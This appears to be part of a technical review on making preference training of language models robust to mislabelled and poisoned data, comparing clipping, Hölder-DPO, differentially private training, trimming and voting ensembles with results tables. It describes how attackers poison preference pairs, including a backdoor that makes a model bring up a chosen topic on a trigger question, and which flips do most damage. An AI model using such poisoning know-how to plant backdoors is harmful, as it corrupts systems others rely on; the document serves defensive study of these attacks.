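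Both groups then trained image classifiers, using CIFAR-10 and its 100-class sibling CIFAR-100. These are the test accuracies in percent with 60% label corruption:

| | CIFAR-10, original | CIFAR-10, replication | CIFAR-100, original | CIFAR-100, replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 40.6 | 44.0 | 11.4 | 26.7 |
| Batch clipping at 0.1 | 44.2 | 67.6 | 9.0 | 12.9 |
| Base-loss clipping | 72.2 | 73.2 | 18.5 | 24.3 |

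In the replication, batch clipping helped a lot on CIFAR-10 and hurt on CIFAR-100. Most of the harm had little to do with wrong labels, since clipping cut CIFAR-100 accuracy from 75.4% to 23.5% even with clean labels. A radius of 0.1 was probably too small for that task. Base-loss clipping also needed tuning. Raising τ from 10 to 50 on CIFAR-100 increased accuracy from 24.3% to 26.9%, level with the ordinary loss. Neither group tried per-example clipping.

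### Clipping the outputs, or moving the threshold

*Mitigating Memorization of Noisy Labels by Clipping the Model Prediction* (Wei, Zhuang and colleagues, 2023) proposes LogitClip, which clips the vector of raw class scores. This limits how far one class can score above the others, which bounds the loss on a wrong label. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 70.9% to 84.4% with random labelling errors at a rate of 50%, and from 68.3% to 86.7% with image-dependent errors at a rate of 40%.

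Their experiments, however, rescaled any vector longer than τ to length 1/τ instead of using plain norm clipping. Unless τ is 1, the length jumps at the threshold, so the map can move two nearby vectors farther apart.

Ye, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Optimized Gradient Clipping for Noisy Label Learning*, keep the base-loss clip but reset its threshold at every step. They fit two bell curves to recent losses and treat the one with the lower mean as the clean examples. They then set the threshold so that the noisy group's average clipped gradient is a chosen multiple of the clean group's. On CIFAR-10, accuracy averaged 74.0% across five kinds of labelling error, against 60.4% with a fixed threshold. The gain was much smaller on labels with real human errors, where accuracy rose from 79.8% to 81.5%.

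Ye and colleagues also tested LogitClip, and it did worse than in the paper that introduced it. When the labelling errors depended on the image, it scored 61.2%, barely above the 60.4% for the ordinary loss.

All of these are image-classification results, and there are specific reasons to doubt that they carry over to preferences:

- At the start of DPO, every pair normally has the same loss, log 2, so the two bell curves have nothing to separate until the policy has learned something.
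- Wei and colleagues searched rescaled lengths up to 5, for tasks with 10 to 100 classes. In a policy that chooses among 100,000 tokens, a score vector of length 5 can't give any token a probability above about 0.15%. Allowing 99% takes a length of about 16.
- If clipping cuts off a reward model's score, the gradient beyond the cutoff is zero, and an honest label can't correct the score any more than a wrong one can distort it.

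There is some direct evidence that reducing the weight of suspicious pairs works on preference data. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) gives less weight to pairs whose score gap is fragile. It tested this on Anthropic's HH dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness preferences, with labels flipped either at random or according to response length. A 2.8-billion-parameter model trained with this weighting ranked test pairs more accurately than models trained with other robust methods. Winsorized DPO, which *PORT* (2026) lists among the methods that limit the influence of outlying pairs, is more similar to clipping.

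### Bounded and redescending influence

An example has bounded influence if its pull on the parameters can't exceed some fixed limit. The influence is redescending if the pull also falls to zero as the example becomes more extreme. Norm clipping bounds the influence but doesn't make it redescending, because a gradient of length 1,000 is only scaled down to the clipping threshold C.

Fujisawa and colleagues ask which versions of DPO have these properties. They calculate how fast the best parameters move when a small share of flipped pairs is added to the data, then let the model's reward for the wrongly rejected response grow without limit.

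| Method | What it changes | Bounded? | Redescending? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | – | Yes | No |
| IPO | Uses a squared loss | No | No |
| C-DPO | Treats each label as slightly uncertain | Yes | No |
| R-DPO | Corrects for an assumed flip rate | Yes | No |
| Dr. DPO | Guards against a worst-case reweighting of the data | Yes | No |
| Hölder-DPO | Uses the loss described below | Yes | Yes |

"Bounded" here assumes that the gradients of the policy's log-probabilities have limited length. For a neural network, per-example clipping could supply that limit.

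The proof covers only the five existing methods in the table. Menon and colleagues' 2020 loss would also be redescending if applied to preference pairs, because its weight τp(1 − p) approaches zero as p does.

### How Hölder-DPO works

For a pair whose label has probability p under the model, Hölder-DPO replaces −log p with

$$\ell(p) = -(1+\gamma)\,p^{\gamma} + \gamma\,p^{1+\gamma}$$

Differentiating with respect to the score gap gives a weight of γ(1+γ)p^γ(1 − p)². The experiments mostly use γ = 2, which makes it 6p²(1 − p)². These are the weights on a wrong label as the model becomes more confident that it is wrong:

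| Score gap against the label | Ordinary DPO | Weight capped at 0.5 | Base-loss clip, τ = 2 | Hölder-DPO, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.066 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.035 | 0.0019 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.0007 | 0.0000007 |

The choice γ = 2 has a special property. Swapping p and 1 − p leaves the weight unchanged, so the wrong label pulls exactly as hard as the honest one and the ratio of 55 becomes 1. The losses for the two labels also add up to a constant, ℓ(p) + ℓ(1 − p) = −1. If a random fraction ρ of the labels are wrong, the expected loss on a pair is therefore

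$$(1-\rho)\,\ell(p) + \rho\,\ell(1-p) = (1-2\rho)\,\ell(p) - \rho$$

For any ρ below one half, the same model minimizes both this loss and the clean loss. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) studies losses with this symmetry and proves that training with them can still improve a policy.

The drawback is that the loss is no longer convex. When the model confidently ranks a pair the wrong way, a correct label does almost nothing to fix it. At the start of DPO, when p is 0.5 everywhere, correct and wrong labels have the same weight of 0.38, so the direction of training depends on which labels are in the majority. An attacker who knew the loss would flip the labels on pairs the model stays unsure about, because those have the highest weight.

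Fujisawa and colleagues also assume that the true model gives flipped pairs a probability close to zero. This assumption fits a labeller who clicked the wrong button. It fails on a close call where honest labellers split 60 to 40, because the flipped label then has a probability of 0.4.

In the first Hölder-DPO experiment, GPT-2 Large was trained to write positive film reviews from 10,000 pairs, with 10% to 40% of the labels flipped at random. Hölder-DPO earned a higher average reward than every other method tested at each level. It can also estimate the share of wrong labels and list the pairs likely to be mislabelled, by ranking pairs by p after training. With 40% flipped and γ = 2, it estimated the share at only 24%, but 93% of the pairs it flagged were mislabelled. Raising γ to 6 improved the estimate to 41% but lowered precision to 83%.

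On a multilingual chat dataset with 40% of labels flipped, GPT-4 compared each model's answers with the dataset's preferred ones. The table shows how often it chose the model's answer:

| | Ministral-8B | NeMo-12B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 58.0% | 60.2% |
| R-DPO | 57.4% | 59.9% |
| Dr. DPO | 60.6% | 62.0% |
| Hölder-DPO | 63.1% | 64.7% |

A gain of about five points over DPO is useful but modest. Fujisawa and colleagues otherwise kept the default settings of a library built on Hugging Face's trainer, so batch clipping at 1.0 was presumably on in most runs, including those with ordinary DPO. They didn't compare against per-example clipping.

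On Anthropic's HH dataset, with no labels deliberately flipped, Hölder-DPO estimated that about 25% of the labels were wrong. Removing the flagged pairs improved every training method. Ordinary DPO on the cleaned data beat Hölder-DPO on the original data, so the Hölder-DPO loss may be more useful for finding bad labels than for the final training run.

### What happens to sincere minorities?

A labeller who disagrees with most others may be making a mistake or may want something different. Fujisawa and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats minority opinions as noise. They consider this reasonable for tasks such as removing toxic text, but inappropriate and potentially harmful for forming opinions or deliberating.

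Suppose 30% of labellers sincerely prefer a blunt answer and 70% a gentle one. The ordinary loss settles at p = 0.7, so the reward model reflects the split. With γ = 2 in the formula above, the expected loss keeps falling all the way to p = 1, as it would if everyone agreed. Clipping also moves p towards the majority view, to 0.79 when the weight is capped at 0.5 and to 0.89 when it is capped at 0.25.

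Whether this changes the policy depends on β. At β = 1, with a reference policy that favours neither answer, ordinary DPO would give the gentle answer 70% of the time. At β = 0.1, the same reward gap multiplies the odds of the gentle answer by about 4,800, so ordinary DPO already almost never gives the answer the minority prefers.

There is little evidence on real disagreements. Fujisawa and colleagues read pairs that their method had removed from the HH data and found many in which the model should have refused the prompt but both responses gave the information. Those labels look more like choices between two bad options than like mistakes or minority views. *PLC-DPO* (2026) argues that such pairs carry no information about preferences, so they are neither clean nor flipped and need separate treatment.

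*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) found that the 20% of pairs with the weakest preferences made a reward model worse on test data, and that reversing their labels helped. But the test labels mostly reflect majority preferences, so agreement with them is a poor measure of whether the model still reflects minority preferences. *When Preferences Diverge* (2025), which studies image generators, notes that minority labels include both mistakes and real differences in taste, but its method reduces the influence of both.

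More labels from new people won't necessarily show whether a label was a mistake, since *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) argues that extra data is unlikely to remove the uncertainty in human preferences. Asking the same labellers again would be more informative, because they will probably change an answer they misclicked and keep one they meant.

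## What do noise, trimming and voting guarantee that clipping alone does not?

Clipping limits how far one example can move the parameters in a single step. Using that to limit a neural network's behaviour requires smoothness constants that nobody can measure reliably. Adding random noise to the clipped gradients or voting among separately trained models can limit behaviour without those constants. Trimming, which drops the most influential preference pairs before training, has a proved guarantee only for log-linear policies.

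### How noise hides a poisoned example

Differential privacy is a property of a randomised training procedure M. Let D and D′ be any two datasets that differ in one example, and let S be any set of possible trained models. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

$$P\big(M(D)\in S\big) \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,P\big(M(D')\in S\big) + \delta$$

Differential privacy was designed to make it hard to tell whether a particular record was in the data. To apply the definition to poisoning, let D be the dataset with one poisoned example, D′ the clean dataset and S the set of models with a backdoor. The chance that training on D produces a backdoor is then at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times the chance with D′, plus δ.

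The usual method for differentially private training, introduced by Abadi and colleagues, clips each example's gradient to a norm of at most C, sums the clipped gradients, and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every entry of the sum before dividing by the batch size. Clipping alone is not differentially private, because a small change in the data can lead with certainty to a different model. Adding noise is not enough on its own either, because a large enough gradient would stand out from it.

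Adding one poisoned example shifts the noisy sum by at most C. The noise has standard deviation σC in every direction, including directions that no honest example uses, so how well it hides the shift depends only on the shift's length relative to σC. That ratio is at most 1/σ, whichever direction the attacker picks. Since this bound doesn't depend on C, a smaller clipping radius doesn't strengthen the guarantee.

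For example, let σ = 1 and suppose the attacker wants the sum to land at least 2C beyond its clean value in some direction. Noise alone moves it that far 2.3% of the time. Adding a poisoned gradient of length C in that direction raises the chance to 15.9%, about seven times as high. For a distance of 4C, the chance rises from 0.003% to 0.13%, about 43 times as high. The factor keeps growing for rarer events, so no single ε bounds it for all of them, and δ has to account for the rest.

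The privacy loss from each step adds up over a run. Random batches keep the total down, because any one example is missing from most steps and the attacker can't know which. The guarantee also covers anything computed from the noisy gradients, so Adam doesn't weaken it, although Adam can remove most of the effect of clipping alone.

### The bound for several poisons

Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, worked out what this means for an attacker who can change k examples. The attacker knows the data and the training procedure but not the random noise. Ma and colleagues change the dataset one example at a time and apply the definition at each change. If an outcome has probability p after clean training, its probability after k changes is at most

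$$e^{k\varepsilon}\,p + \delta\,\frac{e^{k\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}$$

If ε = 2 and we ignore δ, one poisoned example can raise an outcome's probability from 1 in 10,000 to at most about 1 in 1,350. Four can raise it to at most about 30%. With five or more, the upper bound exceeds 100%, so it guarantees nothing.

For very rare outcomes, δ can matter more than ε. If an outcome has a one in a million chance without poisoning and δ is 1 in 100,000, one poisoned example can raise that chance to about 17 in a million, and 10 of those 17 come from δ.

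These probabilities are over the randomness of training. The bound limits how likely a run is to produce a backdoored model, but it doesn't limit how bad that model would be.

Ma and colleagues also attacked two kinds of private learner. The attacks worked when they poisoned enough examples, but they did less damage than the theorem allows. Private training may protect better than the bound suggests, or there may be stronger attacks that nobody has found.

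### What privacy costs a language model

Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025), in *VaultGemma*, describe a Google model with one billion parameters that was private from the start of pretraining. Its guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. These are its scores, in percent, next to those of two models trained without privacy:

| | Easy science questions (ARC-E) | Choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) | Trivia (TriviaQA) |
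|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B | 51.8 | 39.1 | 11.2 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 71.3 | 61.0 | 39.8 |
| GPT-2 1.5B | 51.1 | 47.9 | 6.0 |

Sinha and colleagues conclude that models trained privately are now about as useful as models trained ordinarily were five years earlier. Some of the gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 may have causes other than private training, since VaultGemma used the older data and recipe of Gemma 2. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) scored the factual accuracy of the three models' answers. On questions about AI, VaultGemma averaged 43.2%, Gemma 3 51.9% and GPT-2 27.7%. On science questions, VaultGemma scored about the same as GPT-2, at 39.5% against 39.1%.

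The loss would have been worse without very large batches. VaultGemma's σ was 0.614, which over a billion parameters gives a noise vector of length about 19,000C. A batch of 64 clipped gradients can add up to at most 64C, which is far smaller than the noise, but VaultGemma averaged about 518,000 sequences per batch. Training fewer parameters also helps because it shortens the noise vector. For a layer of 2,000 weights, the same σ gives a length of only 27C.

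The guarantee covers one sequence, which may be only part of a document. Some documents appeared up to seven times in the training data, and each copy counts separately. For seven copies of a poisoned sequence, the factor would be exp(14), or about 1.2 million. For the 250 poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues used, the guarantee would be meaningless. The guarantee is also weaker for replacing a sequence than for adding one, because a replacement counts as a removal plus an addition, and the factor becomes exp(4), or about 55.

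### Private reward models

A reward model can be much easier to protect. In *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, Cho and Sun (2026) froze a two-billion-parameter Gemma model and privately trained only a linear layer on top of it, using 32,000 pairs from Anthropic's HH data. The reward model matched the human label on 58.9% of test pairs at ε = 0.5 and 59.7% at ε = 2.

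Guessing would give 50%, so this reward model is weak, but it scored higher than private DPO, which reached about 52%, and a method that privately trained both a reward model and a policy, which reached about 53%. Those two methods were scored by the probability they gave each response, so the comparison is rough. Quadrupling ε barely changed the result, so the frozen features probably limited accuracy more than the noise did.

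In theory, noise does much less harm to the policy as the dataset grows. Cho and Sun prove that, for a linear reward, the policy's extra loss from privacy shrinks with the square of the number of pairs, while the ordinary error from limited data shrinks only in proportion to that number.

Their policy samples several answers from the reference model and returns the one with the highest private reward. It uses the preference data only through the reward model, so the reward model's guarantee also covers the policy. At ε = 0.5, one poisoned pair can make the policy at most 1.65 times as likely to choose the summary with the invented quotation, apart from δ. Clipping alone gives no such limit for a policy that always takes the top answer. But when two scores are close, the noise may determine which answer the policy returns.

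Protecting the policy's other training data requires clipping and noise in the stages that use it too. In *PrivMedChat*, Bhujel (2026) used both in supervised fine-tuning, reward modelling and PPO to train an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on conversations between doctors and patients. The privacy losses from the three stages add up. At a total ε of 7, one example can multiply the probability of an outcome by up to about 1,100, so a chance of 1 in 10,000 could rise to 11%.

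On 500 biomedical questions, this model scored 54.6%, compared with 63.6% for ordinary PPO and 55.4% for the model before any medical training. It had mostly learned to answer "yes", getting 95% of the questions right when the answer was "yes" and 5% when it was "no". It did get better at predicting doctors' replies, and a panel of three language models preferred its answers to those of a non-private model. But the non-private model had only gone through supervised fine-tuning, so this preference doesn't show that training privately did no harm to the model's performance.

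### Trimming the pairs that could do most damage

In log-linear DPO, flipping a pair's label shifts its gradient by β times d, the difference between the two responses' features. The size of this shift, s = β‖d‖, is the same whichever response the label favours, so a defender who doesn't know which labels are false can still rank every pair by how far a flip would move the gradient.

In their work on robust DPO, Yang and colleagues build two defences on this. Trim-K removes the K pairs with the largest s and trains on the rest. Soft-Trim-K keeps those pairs but gives the pair of rank r a weight of exp(−(K + 1 − r)/τ). With K = 48,000 and τ = 20,000, the weight is 0.09 for the top pair, 0.30 for the pair halfway down, and almost 1 for the last of the K.

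The defended gradient can differ from the gradient of ordinary DPO on clean data for two reasons. Removing honest pairs changes the average, which Yang and colleagues call clean bias, and some flipped pairs may survive the trimming. If there are at most K flips and $s_j$ is the j-th largest score, they prove

$$\text{clean bias} \le \frac{K s_{K+1} + \sum_{j=1}^{K} s_j}{N}, \qquad \text{surviving attack} \le \frac{K s_{K+1}}{N-K}$$

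The distance between the attacked and clean parameters is at most the total divided by the loss's minimum curvature. The KL divergence between the policies is at most half the square of that distance.

The total limit for Trim-K is never lower than the one for undefended DPO. Without any defence, K flips can shift the average gradient by at most $\sum_{j\le K} s_j/N$, and Trim-K's limit on clean bias already includes that sum. Trimming can still help if the actual clean bias is small, but checking this requires the clean labels. Even the limit on surviving flips alone can exceed the undefended limit, because each remaining pair has more weight in a smaller dataset. With 30% of pairs removed, the limit on surviving flips is lower only if $s_{K+1}$ is below 70% of the average score among the removed pairs.

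When only one label is flipped, removing one pair has almost no benefit unless that pair's score is far above all the others. Yang and colleagues say that their bounds don't rank the methods.

### How trimming performed

The main experiment used 160,000 pairs from Stanford Human Preferences and tested three attacks. The first is the earlier attack on the 48,000 pairs with the largest scores, and the second makes 48,000 random flips. The third is a targeted attack, whose flips push the policy away from the reference in the opposite direction to clean training. The table gives the KL divergence from the clean policy, so lower is better. The ridge penalty pulls the parameters towards the reference.

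| | No attack | Random flips | Largest scores | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO with ridge | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Trim-K with ridge | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0 | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Soft-Trim-K with ridge | 0.069 | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |
| R-DPO, told the flip rate | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |

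Trim-K did very well against the attack on the largest scores because it removed every flipped pair. Against the targeted attack, it did worse than no defence. It removed only 42% of the flipped pairs, and it also removed unflipped pairs that would have counteracted the remaining flipped pairs. R-DPO, which corrects for random errors, did best on random flips and worst on targeted ones, so a defence that works on random errors can make a deliberate attack more damaging.

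Yang and colleagues repeated the targeted attack on three datasets, with 6,000 training pairs from each. These divergences cover only two responses per prompt, so they aren't comparable with the ones above:

| Dataset | Labels flipped | DPO | DPO with ridge | Trim-K | Trim-K with ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Human Preferences | 5% | 0.015 | 0.030 | 0.018 | 0.030 |
| | 30% | 0.110 | 0.043 | 0.126 | 0.039 |
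| Anthropic HH | 5% | 0.015 | 0.039 | 0.015 | 0.039 |
| | 30% | 0.120 | 0.072 | 0.150 | 0.071 |
| UltraFeedback | 5% | 0.010 | 0.023 | 0.013 | 0.024 |
| | 30% | 0.071 | 0.032 | 0.077 | 0.030 |

Nearly all of the improvement at 30% comes from the ridge penalty, and trimming adds little. At 5%, the penalty does more harm than the attack, and the gap would presumably be wider with only one flipped label among thousands.

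The defender also has to choose K. The guarantee no longer holds if K is too low, and training loses honest data if it is too high. Setting K to 48,000 on clean labels moved the policy by 0.018 with Trim-K and 0.007 with Soft-Trim-K. In a test with 20% of labels flipped, Yang and colleagues used the clean policy to pick the best K for Trim-K without a ridge penalty. In eight of nine runs, the best choice was to trim nothing.

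In a neural policy, the shift caused by flipping a label changes during training, so the proofs no longer apply. The pattern was similar on a very small network with 30% of labels flipped. Without a ridge penalty, the divergence was higher for Trim-K (0.297) than for DPO (0.213), but with one it was lower for Trim-K (0.115) than for DPO (0.141).

### Voting confines a poison to one model

Voting needs no limit on gradients. The engineer splits the data into S separate parts, called shards, trains one model on each, and has the models vote on every output. A poisoned example sits in only one shard, so it can change only one vote per output, even if it completely corrupts that model.

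Suppose 20 reward models vote on the two summaries, and 14 choose the accurate one. Each poisoned example can move one vote from the winner to the runner-up, which cuts the lead by two. After three poisoned examples the vote is 11 to 9, and after four it is tied. In general, k poisoned examples can't change the result if the lead is at least 2k + 1 votes, so a lead of three is enough to withstand one.

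The voting guarantee holds for any network and optimizer, but only if an added example does not change which shard the other examples go to. Otherwise, one example could affect many models. The models also usually start from the same pretrained model, and a backdoor in it could corrupt every vote.

Levine and Feizi developed this method, Deep Partition Aggregation, for classifiers in 2020. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) extends it to generated text, where the models vote on each token in turn. If a poison changes an early token, everything after it may change, so a guarantee covers the first tokens of an answer only if the poison cannot change the result of any vote on those tokens.

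They split Anthropic's HH data into 20 shards and trained one model on each shard with DPO. The table shows how often the first token was certified and the average length of the certified opening. In a run-off, all 20 models choose between the two leading tokens.

| Model and vote | First token, 1 poison | First token, 9 poisons | Opening, 1 poison | Opening, 9 poisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B, plain | 94.6% | 45.5% | 6.1 tokens | 0.5 tokens |
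| OLMo-1B, run-off | 100% | 62.0% | 8.1 | 0.8 |
| Gemma2-2B, plain | 86.3% | 9.6% | 5.8 | 0.3 |
| Gemma2-2B, run-off | 100% | 42.4% | 8.3 | 0.8 |
| Qwen1.5-4B, plain | 91.8% | 22.5% | 6.3 | 0.5 |
| Qwen1.5-4B, run-off | 100% | 53.9% | 8.0 | 1.3 |

The guarantee covers about eight tokens, or roughly six English words, against one arbitrary poisoned pair. Though this is short, the opening of a response often determines whether a model refuses a harmful request.

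### Ruling out a particular harmful answer

Many changes to an answer are harmless, so Ghitu and Wicker also ask how many poisoned examples it takes to produce one specific harmful text. Their algorithm for this is Targeted Partition Aggregation. Suppose 12 models vote for "Sorry", 6 for "You" and 2 for "Sure", and the attacker wants "Sure". The attacker could make "You" win by changing four votes, but would have to change six to make "Sure" win outright.

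The reported certificates cover an average of 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer when there is one poison, and 8 or 9 tokens when there are nine. If 100 prompts are considered together, the attacker has to spoil many answers with the same few poisons, and the reported figure is at least 21 tokens even with nine poisons.

The certified lengths for harmful answers are too generous if the experiments used the formula as printed in the paper. That formula gives the number of votes the target ends up with, which equals the number of changed votes only if the target started with none. If 300 models vote for a safe answer and 200 for the harmful one, the formula gives 250, but 51 changed votes are enough for the harmful answer to win. The results in the table above use the standard 2k + 1 condition and don't have this problem.

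The same doubt affects the largest experiment. Ghitu and Wicker used supervised fine-tuning to teach 500 small models to call software tools, with 100 examples per shard. They report that changing the typical answer takes at least 249 poisoned examples, or 0.5% of the data. The ensemble chose the right tool 67% of the time, up from 40% before training.

They conclude that supervised fine-tuning is substantially more secure than DPO. But the fine-tuned models chose among 150 tools and had 500 votes, while the DPO models wrote free text and had 20. With 20 votes, even a unanimous result can't be certified against more than nine poisoned examples. A fair comparison would use the same task and the same number of shards.

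### Attack success and running costs

Ghitu and Wicker also tested a real attack, which poisoned 10% of the preference data so that the question "What do you think?" would make the model bring up a chosen topic. In the worst case, a single OLMo model mentioned Tesla 48.9 percentage points more often than a clean model did. With 20 models voting, the increase was 5.7 points, the highest for any ensemble they tested. Batch clipping at 1.5 during the single model's training evidently didn't stop the attack.

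No certificate covers this result, because at a 10% poisoning rate every shard contains poisoned examples. Part of the improvement may also come from shorter training. The single model trained for 5,000 steps and each voting model for only 250, so the voting models had less chance to learn anything, including the backdoor.

Training 20 models, each on a twentieth of the data, takes about as much computation as training one model on all of it. Answering takes more, because every model has to run for every answer. With 500 models on one graphics processor, a response took 150 seconds instead of 0.3. Running them in parallel would restore the speed but would need far more hardware. Training only the last three layers made responses up to 5.9 times faster, but accuracy fell from 67% to 54%.

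A developer could avoid much of this extra computation by using voting only for the reward model, then training a single policy on the combined scores. The median is a suitable way to combine them, because one spoiled model can move it only as far as a neighbouring score. That distance depends on how much the models disagree about the response.

The table compares these methods with clipping and with two methods from earlier sections. N is the number of examples and S is the number of shards.

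| Method | What it limits | Main conditions | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-example clipping | Parameter change in one step: 2ηC/B for a replaced example | Plain gradient descent; limits on behaviour need further assumptions | Extra computation, and slower learning if C is small |
| Clipping with noise | Chance of any outcome: a factor of exp(kε), plus a term for δ | Random batches, hidden noise, and every copy of an example counted | Lower accuracy, or very large batches |
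| Trim-K | Gradient shift from up to K flipped labels | Log-linear policy, flips only, K not set too low | Lost honest data; a proved limit no better than for plain DPO |
| Voting | Whether k poisons can change a given output | Separate shards, a clean starting model, a lead of at least 2k + 1 | Each model learns from N/S examples, and all S must run |
| Abstract Gradient Training | Range of every parameter and output | Known starting point and data order; in practice, small networks and few steps | Intervals far wider than the true effect |
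| Hölder-DPO | Pull of a label that the model finds very unlikely | Wrong labels that really are implausible | Non-convex training, and minority views treated as errors |
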